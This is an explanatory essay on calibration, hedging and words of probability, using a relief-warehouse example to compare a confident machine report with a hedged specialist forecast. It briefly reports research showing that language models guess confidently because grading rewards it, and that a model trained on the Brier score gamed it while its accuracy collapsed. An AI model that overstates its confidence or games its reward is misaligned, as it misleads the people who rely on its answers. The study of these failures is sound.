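# How decision-makers weigh confident machine answers against hedged expert judgments

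## Hedges, calibration and how much weight a source deserves

Until recently, decision-makers almost always got advice from other people. Many now also consult language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Intelligence analysts, weather forecasters and many doctors learn to state how unsure they are, while language models usually answer fluently, at length and in a confident tone. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have each studied part of how this difference affects decisions, in particular whether a confident tone gives a source more influence than its past accuracy justifies.

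Suppose the manager of a relief warehouse must decide today whether to truck medical stock across a border that may close, and has two sources that can't both be followed. A machine-written report states flatly that the crossing will close this week, while a specialist on the region writes that closure is "unlikely but possible". Trucking the stock wastes money if the crossing stays open, but keeping it in the warehouse strands it on the wrong side if the crossing closes.

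### What the two sentences claim

The specialist's sentence contains a hedge, which is any wording that limits how strongly a source asserts a claim, such as "probably", "I am not sure" or "between 30% and 50%". The machine's sentence contains none. Both sentences still convey a stated confidence, which is how sure a source says or sounds it is, regardless of its accuracy. For the arithmetic, we can take the flat "will" to mean a 95% chance of closure and "unlikely but possible" to mean a 35% chance, which leaves a 65% chance that the crossing stays open.

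A source is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it gives 70% turn out true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version from the statistician A. P. Dawid, which requires rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other figure the forecaster uses. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2021) gives an example of miscalibration in which only 60% of the opinions that people hold with 80% confidence are true. Dorst asks the hard question of when such a gap shows that people are irrational. The warehouse manager has an easier problem, because a gap of twenty points misleads the reader whatever caused it.

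No single outcome can test calibration. If the crossing does close, that does not refute the specialist's 35%, since closures ought to follow about a third of such forecasts. A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The same problem applies to ranges. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern counts a person's 90% ranges as calibrated if 90% of them contain the true value, and describes a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A range of one million to one billion for the population of the United Kingdom is accurate but too wide to be useful. An honest hedge can therefore still leave the reader without useful information.

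A hedge can also express either how likely an event is or how good the analysis behind the estimate is, and readers easily confuse the two. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the United States government's main intelligence estimates, separates them by adding a rating of high, moderate or low confidence to its judgments of likelihood. High confidence generally means good information or a question that allows a solid judgment, though the Council warns that such a judgment can still be wrong. Low confidence means fragmentary or doubtful information. A fair coin shows why both are needed, since the chance of heads is 50% but confidence in that figure is very high.

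The specialist might have reached 35% from ten years of border records and two contacts in the ministry, or from one rumour. The difference doesn't affect the manager's choice if it must be made immediately. It does if there is an hour to spare, because a phone call could change the rumour-based estimate a lot and would barely change the other. Analysts sometimes write "unlikely" when they mean that they have little evidence, and readers then take them to mean that the probability is low. The machine's unhedged answer indicates neither the probability nor the strength of the evidence.

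Reliance means acting on or adopting a source's answer, which is different from saying that one trusts it. If a manager sends out the trucks because of the machine's report, the manager has relied on it, regardless of how they would answer a survey about trust. Over-reliance means following a source when it is wrong and one could have done better without it. Following a machine that is right more often than the specialist is not a mistake in itself, and the numbers below assume such a machine.

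### The Brier score

Suppose the machine's reports are right 70% of the time, though their wording implies 95% confidence. The specialist gives each judgment a 65% chance of being right and is right 65% of the time. Which is the better source?

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is one way to judge how much weight a source deserves. For each claim, it takes the difference between the probability the source gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares over many claims. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

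| Source | Stated confidence | Share right | Working | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, as written | 95% | 70% | 0.70 × 0.05² + 0.30 × 0.95² | 0.2725 |
| Specialist | 65% | 65% | 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² | 0.2275 |
| Machine, restated | 70% | 70% | 0.70 × 0.30² + 0.30 × 0.70² | 0.2100 |

With the reports as written, the specialist does better than the machine despite being right less often, but only because the machine's reports are overconfident. If the same reports were stated with 70% confidence, the machine would do better.

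For a source that always states confidence *p* and is right a share *a* of the time, the expected score is *a*(1 − *a*) + (*p* − *a*)². The first term depends only on how often the source is right, and the second is the penalty for misstating that rate. The machine's errors add 0.21 to its score and its overconfidence adds another 0.0625, while the specialist scores 0.2275 with no penalty. The penalty is zero when *p* equals *a*, so a source gets its lowest expected score by stating its real chance of being right. The machine could overstate its confidence a little and still beat the specialist, up to a stated confidence of about 83%. At 95%, it does worse than someone who knows nothing and writes "50%" every time, which scores 0.25.

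A source can get a nearly perfect Brier score by answering wrongly and putting almost no confidence in its answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a language model with the Brier score as its only reward, the model's score improved from 0.487 to 0.005, but its accuracy fell from 31% to about 0.5%. One therefore has to read the Brier score alongside accuracy. In the warehouse case, the two sources are close enough in accuracy for a comparison of their Brier scores to be meaningful.

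### From two reports to one probability

The manager does not have to pick a winner, though. Both reports carry information, and the sensible thing is to combine them.

Odds make this easy. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 95% is 19 to 1 and 35% is 7 to 13. Suppose the manager thought closure as likely as not before reading anything (an even prior), and suppose the two sources worked from separate evidence and make their errors independently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then lets the manager multiply the odds. With the machine at face value:

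19 × 7/13 ≈ 10.2 to 1, or about 91%.

With the machine discounted to its real 70%, which is 7 to 3:

7/3 × 7/13 ≈ 1.26 to 1, or about 56%.

Suppose moving the stock costs $75,000 and prevents a $100,000 loss if the crossing closes. Moving it is worthwhile only if the probability of closure is above 75%, so the stock should be moved at 91% but not at 56%. The situation at the border and what the specialist wrote are the same in both calculations.

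Taking the machine's report at face value also weakens the influence of the specialist's calibrated dissent, a disagreement with the prevailing answer that states its own uncertainty accurately. If the manager discounts the machine's report, the specialist's view lowers the manager's estimate of the chance of closure from 70% to 56%. If the manager takes the report at face value, the same view lowers the estimate only from 95% to 91%, a change that a busy reader could take for agreement. To bring the estimate below 75% in that case, the specialist would have to put the chance of closure below about 14%, which a specialist who believes 35% could do only by overclaiming too.

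An underconfident source, by contrast, gets too little weight. If the specialist states 65% confidence but is right 80% of the time on such questions, the proper odds of closure from that source are 1 to 4. Combining those odds with the machine's discounted estimate gives about a 37% chance of closure. Taking the specialist's 65% at face value would leave the manager's estimate almost twenty points too high.

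The pooled result depends on the even prior. Each source's figure already includes the background rate of closures, so multiplying their odds counts that rate twice, and one has to divide by the prior odds once to correct for this. With an even prior, the division changes nothing. But suppose crossings like this one close in one such week out of five, and both sources have allowed for that. The specialist's 35% is then above the usual rate, so "unlikely but possible" is evidence for closure, even though a reader could take it as evidence against. Pooling 70% and 35% now gives about 83%, which is higher than either source's figure, and the trucks should go.

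The figures so far assume that the sources have separate evidence. If two sources independently reach 70% from an even prior, the pooled figure is 84%. If both merely read the same news agency dispatch, it stays at 70%. When the sources disagree, the right figure depends on what evidence each has seen. If a specialist has read everything the machine drew on, and weighed it competently along with private knowledge, the specialist's 35% already combines the evidence and the manager should use it. If instead the machine's report took in the specialist's notes and a good deal more, the manager should use the machine's discounted 70%. The 56% applies only when their evidence doesn't overlap at all. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and the manager often can't tell where.

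Forecasters have methods for combining estimates that rest on partly shared information. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) models judges who share some information and corrects the simple average of their estimates, which gives the shared information too much weight. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, a set of course notes, recommends giving less weight to estimates whose errors correlate with those of the others. These methods require some idea of how much the sources overlap, but a fluent report seldom shows where its content came from.

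The decision-maker's own reading can overlap with a source's too. People who have no record of an adviser's accuracy can still notice how often the adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, describe what agreement reveals about accuracy. If a judge is right a share *a* of the time on yes-or-no questions and an independent adviser a share *b*, they agree at a rate of *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on only 62% of questions, so a judge who treats agreement as a measure of accuracy will underrate the adviser somewhat. When the two share errors, they agree more often without the adviser being more accurate, and the judge overrates the adviser. This could plausibly happen with a language model whose training text includes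 much of what the manager reads.

### Weight of advice

Real managers do not multiply odds, and the standard way to study what people do instead is the judge-adviser experiment. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) describes the procedure: a person estimates an unknown quantity, receives another person's independent estimate, and then gives a final, possibly revised, answer.

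The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a manager first puts the chance of closure at 40%, reads a source that gives 80%, and settles on 60%, the manager has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the source, so the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it outright gives a weight of 1.

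The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so cases of agreement drop out of the data, even though agreement may well make a person surer. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, use absolute distances, so a person who moves from 40 to 20 after advice of 80 scores 0.5, the same as a person who moves from 40 to 60. The signed formula above gives the first person −0.5. Averages also hide differences in how people respond to advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the usual mean at 0.2 to 0.3, but in their model people first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it whole or compromise. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved three tenths of the way, or from three who copied the advice and seven who ignored it. The difference matters for over-reliance on machines, because the three who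 copied the advice will also copy its errors.

If a judge and an adviser are equally accurate, unbiased and independent, the best weight for the advice is 0.5, because averaging cancels errors. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people tend to place more weight on their own opinion than on the adviser's, which under those conditions gives the advice too little weight. If the adviser's typical error is half the size of the judge's, weighting by the inverse square of the error gives the adviser 0.8. The course notes on combining forecasts suggest, with some doubt, that this rule is a bit too aggressive in practice because errors are seldom independent, and that the plain inverse, which gives about 0.67, is better. Whether a high weight of advice is over-reliance therefore depends on how good the advice was.

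### When a sure tone is a good guide

These formulas require a measure of the source's accuracy, which the decision-maker usually doesn't have. The decision-maker has to judge by the source's tone instead. The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating a source's confidence as a sign of its accuracy.

Deferring to the more confident person can be a good habit. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) give the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants. One friend has heard from her sister, who has eaten at both, that the first is much better. The other friend knows nothing about either. She recommends the first firmly, he defers, and both eat well, even if she never explains her reasons. The game theorists Thomas and McFadyen, who first modelled this heuristic, showed that it leads such pairs to the best joint choice if they want the same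 outcome and express confidence in proportion to what they know. Pulford and colleagues contrast the friends with a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car is good for five more years. The dealer probably knows more than the customer, but the customer would still be foolish to rely on the dealer's confident tone.

Friends who will share a dinner have a reason to be honest about how confident they are, but strangers need some other incentive. Economists call talk "cheap" when it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains how such talk can still inform a listener, chiefly when speaker and listener want similar things. When they do not, and overclaiming carries no penalty, people who know nothing can sound as sure as people who know the answer, so a confident tone no longer distinguishes them. Pescetelli and Yeung write that trusting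 confident sources is justified to the extent that confidence predicts accuracy. For confidence to keep predicting accuracy over time, sources must lose something when they overclaim.

Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time and clients check one claim in ten. They will then catch a false claim about three times in every hundred claims. If sounding certain earns the adviser one extra fee per claim, being caught must cost more than 33 fees before hedging is more profitable. The required loss falls as clients check more often, to a little over three fees if they check every claim.

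Experiments with human advisers fit this reasoning. Sah and colleagues found that overconfident advisers lost credibility when people got free feedback on accuracy. Without feedback, confident advisers were more persuasive whether they were right or wrong. People also bought less feedback on advisers who sounded confident, which is the most worrying result because it means that overclaiming makes advisers less likely to be found out. Palmeira and Heath (2025), however, report in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

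### What an expert and a model lose by being confidently wrong

An expert who predicts a border closure that never comes may lose the client, the next contract or the respect of colleagues. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that people learn the value of expressing uncertainty "in the school of hard knocks", though this is truer of some professions than others. Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers earn their money when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. Experts can also avoid being proved wrong, however poor their calibration, by using phrases such as "unlikely but possible", which fits both a closure and an open border. A hedge without a number may reflect careful judgment or just self-protection, and the manager can't tell which from the wording alone.

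A language model has no reputation of its own to protect. Its developer can lose reputation and customers over bad answers, but that loss changes the model's behaviour only insofar as it affects the tests and rewards that shape the model. Those tests and rewards have mostly not penalised confident errors. Under accuracy-only grading, a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar pressure from human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so that training on their ratings rewards a plausible invention over an admission of ignorance.

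Developers who advertise accuracy can have a reason to leave out a safeguard against wrong answers. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions, then tried asking each model twice and withholding the answer if the two replies conflicted. This lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, because it withheld some correct answers along with the wrong ones. Under a scoring rule deducting one point for each error, the same safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

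They propose printing the penalty next to the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. At *t* = 75%, an error loses 3 points. The machine in the warehouse case, which is right 70% of the time, would then average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points per answer and would do better to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on another scale. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85, so a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.15 on average by answering. The paper adds that such a rule gives an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its real chance of being right.

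Models may also fail to act on a penalty they have been told about. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would lose points for each error, with penalties ranging from a tenth of a point to 100 points. At 100, answering makes sense only for a model that is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly every question. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's reported confidence, results on a very hard exam improved for all ten, so the reported confidence was of some use even though the models had not acted on it.

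Smaller models can look as if they follow a rule to abstain below a confidence threshold when they don't. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so the models were reacting mainly to the wording.

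Models do, however, have some usable measure of their own uncertainty, and they partly act on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the confidence four models expressed in words predicted when they would abstain. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, although at penalties of 3 and 9 points all of them still scored worse than a model that never answers. This is a much weaker check on overconfidence than the one on a consultant who expects the client to remember bad advice.

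A decision-maker can supply some of the missing penalty for error by keeping score, and the machine is easier to check than the expert. Anyone can ask a model 4,326 questions, which is enough to measure an accuracy near 70% to within a point or two. A specialist who got thirteen of twenty forecasts right has a record of 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-40s to the mid-80s. However, a discount applied to the machine's confident answers may be wrong for a report on a possible border closure if it was worked out from trivia questions with known answers.

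## How readers understand and use words of probability

In the warehouse calculations, "unlikely but possible" stood for a 35% chance of closure, but the specialist never wrote 35%. The manager has to turn the words into a number, or at least a feeling about the odds, and then decide how much that should count against the machine's report. The manager may misread the estimate, or may understand it and still give it too little weight. Better wording can prevent misreading but may do nothing about the weighting. Intelligence officers and psychologists have studied misreading for more than sixty years, so the evidence on it is much better than the evidence on weighting.

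### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose staff had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

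The board's disagreement is more worrying than the official's mistake. The members had worked on the sentence together and approved it without agreeing on what the vague phrase meant. It was their twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether they had really agreed on the other twenty-eight.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up rules for what later writers call words of estimative probability, terms such as "likely" or "remote" that analysts use to describe chances. Their first rule was that analysts should never modify the word "possible" and should keep it for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they can't estimate. Kent points out that any of ten horses can possibly win a race, even the one with three legs. The warehouse specialist's sentence breaks this rule. "Possible" adds nothing to "unlikely", and a reader may well take it as raising the odds.

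Kent and Foster made a table matching phrases to odds for everything they could estimate. They first tried to attach odds to eleven phrases, but saw that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. For the final version, they started from the numbers and used five grades between impossibility and certainty. Kent's own use of the table was slightly inconsistent. It puts "probably not" at about 30% and lists "unlikely" as a synonym, but his note to readers explains "unlikely" as about one chance in four.

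Some of Kent's colleagues resisted giving words of probability precise meanings. Kent called them "poets", which he did not mean kindly, and called his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds, and one of them accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. Kent admitted they had one strong point, which was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and those readers will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it.

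Wark tested how far people agree on the meaning of such expressions in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay. He asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a percentage on 41 expressions, and counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. Only sixteen expressions met that standard. "Probably" did well, with analysts most often choosing 75% and policy officers 70%. "Serious possibility" failed because only about half of each group came within ten points of that group's most common answer. Wark reports that policy officers generally read the terms as lower than analysts did, which fits Kent's story, but for "serious possibility" they most often chose 70% and the analysts 60%. He also warns that the survey was informal and that people who disliked putting numbers on words probably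 didn't return it.

"Unlikely" also passed. Both groups most often chose 20%, and about four in five answers fell between 10% and 30%. So if a specialist writes "unlikely" to mean a 35% chance of the closure, most such readers will think the specialist means a lower chance.

### The official scales

After the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 war in Iraq, intelligence organisations made rules for stating probabilities. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all of them chose standardised words. In the United States, the rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

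| Kent, 1964 | Directive 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, up to 5% |
| – | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% |
| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% |
| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% |
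| – | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% |
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% and above |

The directive has a second row of terms for the same ranges ("remote", "highly improbable" and so on) and discourages analysts from mixing the two rows. The British scale has gaps between its ranges. Defence Intelligence (2023), the branch of the Ministry of Defence that devised the first version, explains that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. Because of these gaps, a British analyst who thinks an event is exactly as likely as not has no term for it. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London, which probably makes it harder for the two allies to interpret each other's reports. Language models use the same words but aren't bound by either standard.

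Under Directive 203, the specialist's "unlikely" could mean anything from 20% to 45%, but in the warehouse case the manager's decision is the same across that range. If the manager discounts the machine's 95% to 70%, as before, combining it with the specialist's estimate gives a 37% to 66% chance of closure, which is below the 75% at which moving the stock pays. The manager would have to read the specialist's words as more than 56% to justify moving it. If the manager takes the machine's 95% at face value, the combined chance is 83% to 94%, high enough to justify moving the stock anywhere in the specialist's range.

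Analysts may not use the scale much. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, published in The Cipher Brief, a former American analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments and thinks only a tiny percentage followed the directive's framework. This is one person's recollection, but it is plausible that people who write "likely" all day do not stop to check a table. The article proposes cutting the scale from seven grades to four.

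### Why confidence levels have not worked well

Analysts have found it hard to apply the National Intelligence Council's second rating, of high, moderate or low confidence in the analysis behind an estimate, even though it is clearly defined. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examined the Council's 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, whose opening pages explain the difference between likelihood and confidence. The key judgments nevertheless use "confidence" 19 times to express how likely something is to be true, and never give both ratings for the same judgment. A policymaker who read "with moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme could not tell whether the chance of a restart was nearer 20% or 60%.

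Carelessness is only part of the explanation. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, points out that the same factors matter for both the probability and the confidence rating. In its example of two invented countries, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" makes sense with moderate confidence, but "almost certainly" with low confidence doesn't, because someone with poor information shouldn't be almost certain. The two ratings are easy to separate for a coin toss because everybody knows how coins work, but few questions about foreign governments are understood that well.

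The agencies also never settled what the confidence levels measure. The paper reports that they agreed on three levels and all put the quality of sources first, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many products seem to default to "moderate". After senior readers complained, Directive 203 was changed in 2015 to forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The paper concludes that the confusion persisted after the change.

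Readers also blend ratings of confidence with ratings of probability. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Confidence terms shifted the centre of the range of figures readers thought plausible more than they changed its width, among experts and nonexperts alike. Lower confidence should widen the range and leave its centre roughly where it was. A specialist who adds "low confidence" to prompt a phone call to the ministry may only change the manager's estimate of the odds.

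Under the British version, analysts should also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. This is more useful than the rating because a manager who reads "This rests on one rumour, and the ministry could settle it" knows what to do next, rather than having to guess from "low confidence".

### How far readings spread

In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart that linked twelve people to an insurgent group. Each link was labelled with one of eight English probability terms, seven from the British yardstick and one from the American scale. Participants circled the chance, from 0% to 100%, that each person belonged to the group. Their answers for "remote chance", which British analysts use for 5% or less, ranged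 from 5% to 65%. Across the eight terms, the gap between the highest and lowest answers averaged 64 percentage points.

That measure is harsh because one careless answer can stretch it, and the typical reader did much better. The median reading of "unlikely" was 30%, the middle of the British range, and the medians for "likely" and "highly likely" were within five percentage points of the middle of their ranges. Individual readers were also fairly consistent, giving the same figure 84% of the time when a term came up again. Most of the variation is between readers, so a writer can be right about what "unlikely" means on average and still mislead the person who has to decide.

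Even the median reader badly misread two terms. The median estimate was 30% for "remote chance" and 10% for "highly unlikely", which reverses the order of the two lowest grades on the scale. For "realistic possibility" it was 60%, whereas British analysts mean just under 50%. Kent would have recognised this second problem, because the term only adds an adjective to "possibility". The participants weren't native speakers of English, which may partly explain the misreading of "remote chance", but these scales also have to serve allied officers who read English as a second language.

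The researchers also tried replacing the words with darker or thicker lines. People disagreed about the lines as much as they did about the words.

Readers tend to take words for very high or very low probabilities as less extreme than intended. This is partly because a reader who misjudges a 2% chance has almost no room to err downwards, so scattered errors raise the average. The largest body of evidence on the question comes from climate science, and it shows the same pattern. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses "very likely" to mean a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" to mean one below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked members of the public to read sentences from one of the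 panel's reports and say what probability each conveyed. The participants' answers were consistently less extreme than the panel intended. They also varied widely, partly in line with people's politics and prior views on climate change, which suggests that readers interpret vague words in light of what they already believe.

Budescu's readers who saw the numerical range next to each term told the terms apart better, agreed with one another more and came closer to the panel's definitions, whatever their politics. Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). The pattern was much the same everywhere: readers who saw only the words again gave estimates closer to 50% than the panel's definitions, and adding the ranges again helped.

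*Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* (2015) cites evidence that people take the same term to mean a higher probability when it describes a severe outcome. A relief manager may therefore read "unlikely" as more probable when it describes a border closure than when it describes rain.

Putting the numerical range beside a probability word helps readers much more than making them look it up. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, had 924 people read statements that used Directive 203's terms. One group saw the range in brackets in the sentence. Others could click to open the table or hover over the term to see the range, and a control group got no guide. Only the brackets helped much. With them, readers' own ranges overlapped the official ones by 66% on average, against 32% in the control group. Official scales are often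 put in a glossary at the back of a report, which takes readers about as much effort to consult as clicking to open the table.

The overlap score unfairly penalized readers for giving a range narrower than the official one. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60% to 70% lost marks, although that range is entirely within the official 55% to 80%. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021) rescored the data without that penalty. Agreement rose in every group, and the brackets kept their advantage. The same paper describes an experiment on NATO's scale with 1,202 people, in which ranges alone also did better than words alone.

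An institution could instead change its definitions to fit its readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from the way people already use the terms, and readers understood these better than the official climate and intelligence scales. For "very likely", their methods gave a range starting at 65% or 75%, far below the climate panel's 90%. The drawback is that the panel would need another phrase for 90%, and readers interpret the strongest phrases as less extreme than intended.

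### Words to send, numbers to receive

Experts use numbers surprisingly little, given how well they work. Part of the reason is the preference paradox, which Ido Erev and Brent Cohen named in 1990. People like to express their own uncertainty in words but prefer to get other people's in numbers. Words are easy and natural for speakers and don't commit them to much, but listeners who have to make a choice want to know what the speaker actually thinks.

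In Irwin and Mandel's study, most of the nonexperts, reading as consumers of intelligence, preferred probabilities expressed in numbers rather than words. The analysts, who write intelligence reports for a living, split about equally. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative, so the analysts who preferred words seem to have accepted that they were giving up some information.

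Readers' sense of what a probability word means may also be less fixed than they think. Irwin and Mandel asked experts and nonexperts for a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound for what "likely" and "unlikely" meant, with other tasks between the questions. About a quarter of the experts and more than half of the nonexperts gave inconsistent figures.

### The pull of "unlikely" and "a chance"

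A specialist who thinks a border crossing has a 35% probability of closing could write either that "there is a chance" it will close or that it is "unlikely" to close. "A chance" draws the reader's attention to the reasons why the crossing might close, while "unlikely" draws it to the reasons why it might not. Psychologists call this property directionality, and it means that a word of probability also works as advice.

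Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun (1999), in *The directionality of verbal probability expressions*, asked people whether a woman with migraines should try a long and costly treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" it would help her, and others read that this was "quite uncertain". Readers took both phrases to mean a chance of around 30%. Yet about nine in ten recommended the treatment after the first phrase and only about a third after the second. Of those who read "about 30–35%" instead, a little under 60% recommended it.

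Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, similarly found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the opposite. This is a problem for intelligence analysts, whose rules forbid them to recommend policy. An analyst who writes "unlikely" because the directive assigns that word to a 35% chance also unintentionally advises the reader to disregard the possibility. Kent wrote in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but that "unlikely" will probably sound more negative than the writer intends, and that avoiding this takes a few more words.

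Directionality makes misreading hard to detect. A manager may correctly understand "unlikely" to mean about 35%, and say so if asked, but still act as if it meant 10%.

### When the reader understands and discounts

Suppose the manager has discounted the machine's answer to 70%, reads the specialist's sentence and still puts the chance of closure at 70%. Two different readings of the sentence could lead to that figure. The manager may have understood that the specialist meant 35% and ignored it. Or the manager may have read "unlikely but possible" as even odds, which add no information to an even prior, and then combined the two reports correctly.

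The weight of advice has the same ambiguity. A manager who moves from 70% to 56% after hearing from a specialist who meant 35% has gone 0.4 of the way to the specialist's estimate. But if the manager thought the specialist meant 50%, the weight given to the advice as understood was 0.7. An experimenter who wants to know whether people discount hedged advice has to give the hedge as a number or ask readers what number they took from the words, because otherwise misreading will look like distrust.

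Direct evidence on whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in the writer comes mainly from research on public statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. In one experiment, readers saw a news item reporting that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Some versions gave only that figure, some added a numerical range, and some stated in words that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

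A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), helps to explain the difference. Readers rated a statistic as more uncertain when it came with a verbal statement of uncertainty, but not when it came with a numerical range. The average rating was 3.72 with no mention of uncertainty, 3.70 with a range and 4.54 with a verbal statement, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. The pattern was similar but weaker for statements about the future. The result for ranges is reassuring for writers who fear losing their readers' trust, though less so if readers passed over the range without taking it in.

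These results are evidence against the idea that people punish any admission of uncertainty, but they don't settle the warehouse case. The experiments measured trust rather than reliance. The figures came from official statisticians rather than an individual expert, and nobody flatly contradicted the hedged version. A small loss of trust might matter little when there is one source, and rather more when the reader also has a confident competing answer.

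The outcome of a forecast also affects the forecaster's credibility. Earlier work had suggested that forecasters who use numbers keep more credibility than those who use words. Collins and Mandel reproduced this only when a forecaster had given an event a low probability and it happened anyway. When the event did not happen, the forecaster who had used words kept more credibility, and for high-probability forecasts the format made no difference. Directionality would explain this. "Unlikely" suggests that the event won't happen, so readers treat it as a prediction and judge it right or wrong, while "20%" commits the forecaster less in either direction. Specialists who warn of rare disasters have the most to gain from numbers, because people remember the disasters that happened after being called "unlikely".

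### The analysts' case for words

The UK government's official reason for using words of probability is that most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could make them look more precise than they are. Others doubt that readers are comfortable enough with numbers.

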